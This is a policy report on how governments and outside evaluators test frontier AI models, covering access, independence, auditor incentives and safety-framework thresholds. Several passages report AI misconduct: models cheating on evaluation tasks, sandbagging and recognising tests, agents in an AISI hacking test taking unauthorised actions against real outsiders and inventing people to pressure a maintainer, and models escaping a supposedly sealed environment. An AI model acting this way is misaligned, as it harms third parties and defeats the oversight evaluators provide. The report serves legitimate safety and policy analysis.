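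Tests lower on the ladder would have suggested a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had novices solve biology problems on a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also took. In the laboratory, participants had to handle the cells and DNA themselves, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

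Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The mid-2025 models were often wrong. For example, they recommended the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong way to join them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

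An official reading the trial at the end of 2026 can therefore conclude that most novices fail at this work with only the internet, and that mid-2025 models probably did not make success more than about 2.6 times as likely. She can't conclude that current models are equally unhelpful, because one of the reasons for the poor result has weakened. But novices still have to carry out the advice by hand, so she can't assume that better advice has made many more of them succeed. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. She would need a new trial to learn how much the newer models help.

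A minister can find out how useful a new trial would be before it is run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only opinions, but they give her some idea of how much a result should change her budget.

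A trial like this takes too long to inform the launch of a particular model. This one took a team of four more than a year to set up, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The METR essay, by one of the people who ran the trial, proposes running one about every six months, with quick tests of each model in between. This schedule suits models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can strengthen the filters after a bad result, but it doesn't suit models that people can download.

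### What a test with no successes supports

Officials will often get reports in which the model never succeeded. How reassuring this is depends on how many times the testers tried.

If a model has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still reasonably consistent with 50 failures is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.058. So after 50 failures in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. For 300 failures in a row, it gives 1%.

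A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 50 trials in a test. Whether such a low success rate matters depends on the threat. A hacker who can run the model a thousand times overnight would expect ten successes, while a criminal who gets only one attempt before the police notice would probably fail. Testers should find out which threat the decision-maker has in mind before deciding how many trials to run.

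Repeating one task 300 times can't replace trying 300 different tasks. If a file the task needs is missing from the test environment, the model will fail every time, and the testers will learn only that the file is missing.

### Why "not found" doesn't mean "cannot"

Even many failures show only what the model can't do as the testers set it up. A test gives only a lower bound on ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. Testers need further assumptions to conclude from a failure that the model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main ones: the testers have thought of every route to harm, a model that fails the test task is also unable to do the real one, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

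Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to defend these assumptions when the threat is human criminals, whose methods experts can anticipate. They currently see no way to defend them when the threat is a model acting on its own, which might find a method no human would think of.

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full ability because they don't give it enough to work with. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests of hacking on simulated networks. When testers let models process 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when this software summarised earlier work so the model didn't lose track of it.

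Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited loopholes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. NIST describes agents that looked up answers online or found the fix in a software project's history. In one experiment, researchers made tasks impossible to complete honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

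Cheating can also weaken a reassuring result. If a model takes a shortcut, the testers don't find out whether it could have done the task properly. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 50 attempts and fails the other 30. Only those 30 failures are evidence that it can't do the task, so its highest plausible success rate is about 10%, rather than the 6% it would be if it had failed all 50. Refusals have the same effect, because declining a task doesn't show that a model is unable to do it.

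A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of samples with this threat, compared with none without it. OpenAI treats the correct answers as reassuring and the suspicion as a reason for caution. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently when it isn't.

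OpenAI advises outside evaluators to match the set-up to the claim they want to make:

- To show what a model can do, they should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would have.
- To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget.
- To test safeguards, they should attack them as a determined expert would.

After running a test, evaluators should read samples of the model's work for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model saw the answers in training, and publish what they find with the score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report it as a lower bound on the model's ability.

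This is good advice, although it comes from a company the evaluators are supposed to check. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent. That probably improves the results, but it makes evaluators depend on OpenAI's tools to examine OpenAI's models. The advice also leaves out propensity evaluations, because OpenAI thinks researchers still need to learn how the set-up affects these evaluations.

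### Who should build which test

The people best able to build a test are sometimes the ones an official should trust least to build it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements. A government institute can build the test itself, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the companies but costs a lot. It can hire outside experts to work with its staff, which brings in specialist knowledge but takes coordination. It can give grants to independent groups, which encourages new ideas and lets several groups check each other's work but gives the institute less control over quality. Or the AI company can build the test, which is cheap and uses the company's expertise but gives it a reason to make the test easy.

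To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can build the test, considering subject knowledge, technical skill, money, and access to the model and to classified information. Among those who can, they prefer whoever would work quickly and has the right incentives. They give more weight to independence when the possible harm is greater, and are more willing to let a company do the work if a public body could easily check it.

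Thurnherr and colleagues would have a government institute build the test for whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the testers may need secret information and deep access to the model. They would pay several independent groups to build tests of whether a model helps novices use biology that is already public, and perhaps require companies to build some too. They recommend the same mix for tests in which people with only an ordinary user's access attack a model's cyber safeguards.

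They expected uplift studies to be fairly cheap because such studies require little technical development. But the trial by Hong and colleagues was expensive, and a small independent group couldn't pay for one like it alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded that trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

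Britain may be moving toward a similar mixture on a larger scale. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The money would easily pay for regular laboratory trials, but up to two-thirds of it would come from companies with an interest in the results. Registering the design and analysis in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, makes it harder for a funder to influence the conclusions.

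### The risks of realistic tests

A realistic test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents were supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Staff had given them open internet access, which a human attacker would have, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

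AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

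The agents had been doing this for up to three days when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test itself.

Some critics thought the agents obviously should never have had open internet access, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Others said testers shouldn't be surprised when models they told to hack then hack something. This is partly fair, because AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised AISI for publishing some of its prompts,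 which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after similar incidents.

The incident is better evidence of what these models can do than of how often they would do it. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The conditions also differed from those of public use, and AISI couldn't tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

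Cutting a test off from the internet is hard. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 runs of the company's own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models were supposed to be in a sealed environment, and their prompts said they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment.

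AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs tests and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. They also check that the agent can solve the task in the way they intended.

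These controls make the tests safer but also less like a real attack. If an agent fails on a restricted network, testers have to consider whether it would have succeeded with full internet access. Because of the incident, AISI also went about two months without its highest-risk hacking tests, while developers were releasing new models and officials might have wanted the results.

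## Getting access to models without losing independence

Before a model's release, only its developer can give an evaluator access to it. AISI and CAISI can't compel developers to provide access, so they have to negotiate for it, as private evaluators do. The terms affect what evaluators can find out and whom they can tell.

### What an evaluator has to negotiate

Evaluators first need to know which version of a model they are testing, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Results from that test would tend to overstate the danger of the released model. If a developer instead improves a model after the test, the results may make it look safer than it is. Evaluators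 should ask for a written list of later changes and the right to rerun the most important tests on the final version.

The evaluator and developer must also agree on whether the model's safeguards will be on or off. Testers need them on to measure the safeguards themselves, but off to measure the model's abilities, since otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and warned that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

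A company's internal information helps evaluators decide what to investigate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this information into training data, deployment plans, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Sharing even a little of it can help. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this. With the full internal reports, it could have checked whether OpenAI's tests were sound.

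Time is often the scarcest resource for evaluators. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though AISI had once planned to spend one to two weeks on even its lightest round of tests. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

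Companies have good reasons to want some confidentiality. An account of how testers got past a biology filter could help a terrorist do the same, and technical details could help a rival copy the model. But their agreement with testers should state which facts are confidential, for how long, and who settles disputes. Otherwise the confidentiality terms may cover the test result itself, as they did in METR's pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

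An evaluator can keep a company's secrets and still have the right to publish if the company has until a fixed date to correct errors and remove information they agreed to keep confidential, but can't block the report. The terms for METR's 2026 report on rogue AI agents came close to this.

Evaluators also need a right to warn authorities about urgent dangers. Suppose testers find on a Friday that a model can break into hospital networks, and its developer plans to release it on Monday. The testers need to be free to tell a security agency that day, without the developer's consent, because publishing the finding would take too long and might help attackers. Outsiders usually can't check whether an evaluator has this right. Developers grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point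 out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last column of the table translates their descriptions into claims an evaluator could make.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator could claim |
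|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters off | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, how its safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether a search for obvious dangers found any |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on chosen examples; see the probability of each piece of an answer; see how the filters respond | Deployment settings and a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | How likely certain dangerous outputs are, and how well safeguards withstand a targeted attack |
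| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings; test the filters separately | Full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Whether the company's own results hold up, and whether there are signs of a hidden ability |

AL1, or "black-box" access, lets evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. It suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk. With AL2, or "grey-box" access, evaluators can retrain the model on examples of the task they are testing. If the model succeeds after a little of this training, its earlier failure was probably a refusal or a poor attempt.

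Seeing probabilities also saves a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming a particular poison in answer to a question. An evaluator with black-box access would need 30,000 attempts without that answer to rule out a rate that high, using the rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. With grey-box access, she can calculate the probability from a single prompt. This works for a short, specific answer but helps much less with a plan for a cyberattack, which the model could word in millions of ways.

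AL3 is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine the numbers a model computes as it works and look for patterns associated with lying or deliberate underperformance. On models that anyone can download, researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour they had missed by prompting. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a company's closed model.

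White-box access has become more valuable as models get better at recognising tests, because an evaluator who can only read a model's answers can do little about the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, most often stated that they might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

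Deeper access carries risks for the company. A tester who can see the model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and some of its design. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording what they do. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has also worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, on evaluating models while keeping data confidential.

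Charnock and colleagues conclude that the leading companies could provide AL2 access now. But the week or less that evaluators got with some Claude models falls short even of AL1. The paper had to rely on public information, so some evaluators may already have better access than it describes. More information can't always make up for a lack of access. For example, a description of the training data won't reveal a back door that evaluators could find only by looking inside the model. Evaluators should therefore publish their access level with their results, because finding no dangerous capability means much less after a week of prompting than after a month that included retraining the model.

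### What American developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that all five major American developers had now joined, but it didn't count Meta.

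The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let specialists from other government agencies take part, which private evaluators can rarely offer. A tester who knows how a foreign intelligence service attacks power stations can try the same methods with a new model. But NIST announced no minimum testing time, right to publish or power to delay a launch.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for such a small office, but a quick set of questions and two months of red-teaming could each count as one evaluation. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for future testing in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

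### How AISI lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI couldn't become a customer after the release either, because only approved partners could use the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. METR, an American group, took part in testing for the release. Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

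AISI soon had the same problem with a second company. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

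Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the Americans wanted time to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense if a model can find unfixed security flaws. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and de Zoete told MPs that AISI could still test models representing the industry's main jumps in capability.

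British ministers got the access back by lobbying. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports him saying that a summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. When reporters asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

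AISI's access has lasted so far. It tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, alongside METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design. On 1 December it published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Microsoft also announced an agreement with AISI in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But AISI still has no legal right to any of these models, and the White House could repeat its request before the next launch.

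Britain can partly prepare for AISI losing access to models. It could ask each company to promise notice and a written reason before withdrawing access, and arrange for an American evaluator to run AISI's tests if AISI can't. Ministers would then still get some information, but neither step would stop a determined White House from cutting AISI off.

### Do evaluators depend too much on the companies?

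An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. This can affect the results even if nobody lies. The evaluator might choose milder wording, leave out a doubtful finding or drop a test that the company dislikes.

The timing of AISI's exclusion shows how hard it is for outsiders to rule out such pressure. In August, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the unauthorised actions in its hacking tests. Weeks later, Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model from AISI. Nothing public connects the two events, and the reason Anthropic gave applied to every organisation outside the US. Still, a cautious evaluator who noticed the sequence might soften its next report.

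Confidentiality terms that let companies block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in four. If the companies block two of those four reports and none of the others, the public sees eight reports, two of which describe serious problems. The rate of serious problems appears to be 25% when it is 40%.

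Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer, both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees may have friends at a company they test or own shares in it, and current evaluators may hope to work there one day.

Industry funding creates a more familiar conflict of interest. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Industry funds other work more directly, including part of the laboratory trial with novices and much of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab.

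Evaluators can point to reports that must have been unwelcome to the companies, such as AISI's on jailbreaks and METR's on rogue deployments. Former employees also know where a company is likely to have cut corners. And the companies need the evaluators to some extent, because it would embarrass a company if METR publicly refused to work with it.

These replies show that evaluators don't just repeat what companies want them to say, but not how often they hold back, since outsiders can't count the findings they left out. The companies also need evaluators in general more than they need any particular one. If Anthropic falls out with METR, it can hire another evaluator, but there is no other developer of Claude for METR to work with.

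Government funding removes the financial conflict of interest, but evaluators still need access to companies' models. This funding also makes them depend on politicians, who may want good relations with the industry, as CAISI's critics fear.

### Conflict rules and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between a company and an auditor would have to wait before starting work. They also want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies.

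Waiting periods keep out people who could do the work, and there are few of them. Rules also need to state what a candidate must do to resolve a conflict of interest. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead CAISI in 2026. He lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If a published rule had said that giving up his shares was sufficient, he could have pointed to it, and future candidates would know what to expect.

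Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Unlike Charnock's access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives, these describe how far other people can rely on the evaluator's conclusion. The assurance levels also cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
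|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
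| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a full audit. At AAL-1, an honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion because the company withheld something. The levels don't make an auditor honest, so they need to come with the rules on conflicts of interest. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could expect more work if companies adopted it. They aren't neutral about the demand for audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

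On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results. The accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't name the auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also doesn't set a common method of testing, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*.

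The companies' first deadlines became public on 6 December. They agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. So the companies will hire auditors before settling the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check. Unless they agree otherwise, each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Logan Koepke, a civil rights specialist quoted by AP, asked what role government testing plays if companies are hiring their own evaluators. One possible role is to check the auditors' work, an approach that worked well in an experiment on pollution.

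### When Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants subject to audits, randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual.

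Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Independent technicians visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and repeated their measurements. They did the same at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how accurate the reports were under each system.

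Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% did. So at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit were reported as complying. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had picked numbers that would let the plants pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the false reports were mostly due to how the plants hired and paid auditors, rather than who became an auditor.

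Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report was riskiest for these plants.

This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of plants differed in some other important way. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements.

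### Would this work for a handful of AI developers?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could pay evaluators from it. No company could then reward a favorable report with more work. AISI and CAISI already have this protection because taxpayers fund them.

Assigning evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who angered one plant's owner could work for many others. Six companies signed the White House accord, and an evaluator who lost access to one would lose a sixth of that market. This makes it more important to stop companies from choosing their evaluators. But evaluators are few and have different skills, so a purely random draw might send biologists to test a model's hacking ability. The body running the fund could instead draw from a list of groups qualified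 for each kind of test.

To repeat the measurements, a second team would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and tools. Even then, two honest teams could get different results by chance, such as 2 successes in 50 attempts and 6 in 50. The second team could also read the first team's transcripts to check how it marked them, without running the model again. AISI or CAISI could do this for a random sample of private audits.

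Checks by a second team can catch exaggeration as well as leniency, whereas central payment doesn't address exaggeration. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to make plants look clean. AI evaluators may similarly want to keep a company happy, but they can also win attention with a frightening result, as Leicht argues.

A technician can measure the particulates in a chimney and compare them with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no such measurement for some of what they judge. For example, two honest experts can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model tried to deceive someone. It would be reasonable to pay evaluators for accuracy on narrower questions, such as whether an attack they reported gets past a filter. But paying them to agree with a second team about a model's intentions would mostly reward them for guessing what that team will say.

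There are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment by dividing companies into two large groups, but researchers could randomise something smaller, such as individual tests. Each time a developer releases a model, the fund could draw lots to decide which tests go to an assigned evaluator and which to one the company chose. Over several years and dozens of releases, researchers could see whether the assigned evaluators reported more problems.

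The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, and a regulator could punish them for what the auditor found. In most places, an AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to give it access to the model. Better ways of choosing and paying auditors would probably make their reports more honest, but the Gujarat results give much less reason to expect companies to act on honest reports alone.

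## Agreeing with companies in advance what a result will trigger

A company that waits for a test result before deciding how to respond will have to decide while its launch date approaches and its rivals release models. In an if-then commitment, the company promises in advance to take a stated action if a test shows a stated result. Safety frameworks are largely collections of such promises, some much more precise than others.

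### The eight parts

Suppose a company promises to sell a model only to vetted customers if the model can complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. To make this promise usable, the company has to write down eight things.

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability feared | Breaking into well-defended networks without expert help | Staff argue about whether a high score matters |
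| Test | Tasks on a simulated network, timed on human experts | The company picks an easy test after seeing how the model does |
| Threshold | Success on half of the eight-hour tasks | Any score can count as acceptable |
| Safety margin | An alarm at four-hour tasks | The model passes the limit between two tests |
| Response | Vetted customers only, until the filters withstand 100 hours of expert attack | Managers invent a response days before the launch |
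| Who decides | A named executive, whom the board can overrule | Everyone assumes that someone else will act |
| Who is told | The board, the evaluator and a government agency, within two days | The company can break its promise without anyone noticing |
| How the rule may change | With public notice and reasons, and never while a model is under test | The company loosens the rule just before it applies |

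Companies can easily leave their planned response vague. A company could keep a promise to "add safeguards" by adding a filter that anyone can get around. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, therefore want companies to pair each risk threshold with a threshold for how well the safeguards work, such as the 100 hours in the example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, objects that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the company's safeguards against misuse.

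A test can also stop working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. An if-then commitment should state which rule applies while evaluators replace a broken test, so that the company is not left without a threshold.

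The company must also decide beforehand how to count refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

Rules for changing the commitment matter most when a model is close to a threshold. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stronger "ASL-3" protections, it also narrowed them by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor change. Anthropic published the change and may have had good reasons for it, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a company weakening a requirement because it was about to miss it.

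### How early the alarm should sound

Models improve between tests, so an alarm set at the limit may go off too late. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models in early 2023 had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert less than 10 minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take an expert over an hour, and the length of task they could manage was doubling about every eight months.

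At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/8) in *m* months. If a company tests every four months, the tasks a model can complete could be 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, times as long by the next test. For a limit of eight hours, the company has to set the alarm at 8 ÷ 1.4, or just under six hours. If it then needs four more months to build safeguards, the length could double over the full eight months, so it has to set the alarm at four hours.

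AISI calls eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. The table shows how much a shorter doubling time would affect an eight-hour limit.

| Testing and building time | Alarm if length doubles every 8 months | Alarm if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 4 months, safeguards ready | 5.7 hours | 4 hours |
| Tests every 4 months, safeguards take 4 months | 4 hours | 2 hours |
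| Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 6 months | 2.8 hours | 1 hour |

Anthropic's experience shows that margins are hard for companies to keep. Its first framework included a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model over a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. At the growth rate AISI reported, that change alone would require lowering the alarm for an eight-hour limit from about 6.2 hours to 4.8.

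The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but capabilities jump from one model to the next. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. If a company tests only finished models, its results could go from well below the alarm to well above the limit in one step, so it should also test models during training.

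An early alarm will sometimes go off for a model that never becomes dangerous. These false alarms are less of a burden if the company only has to start building safeguards at that point, and has to restrict the model only when it reaches the limit. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule, under which staff must start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

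### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI used the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to judge Astra.

| Part | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities feared | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Help with chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement |
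| Test | Mostly left open; the company argues from the evidence it has | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert studies if needed |
| Response | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI |
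| Role of outsiders | Anthropic aims to have outside experts review its risk reports | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic won't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |

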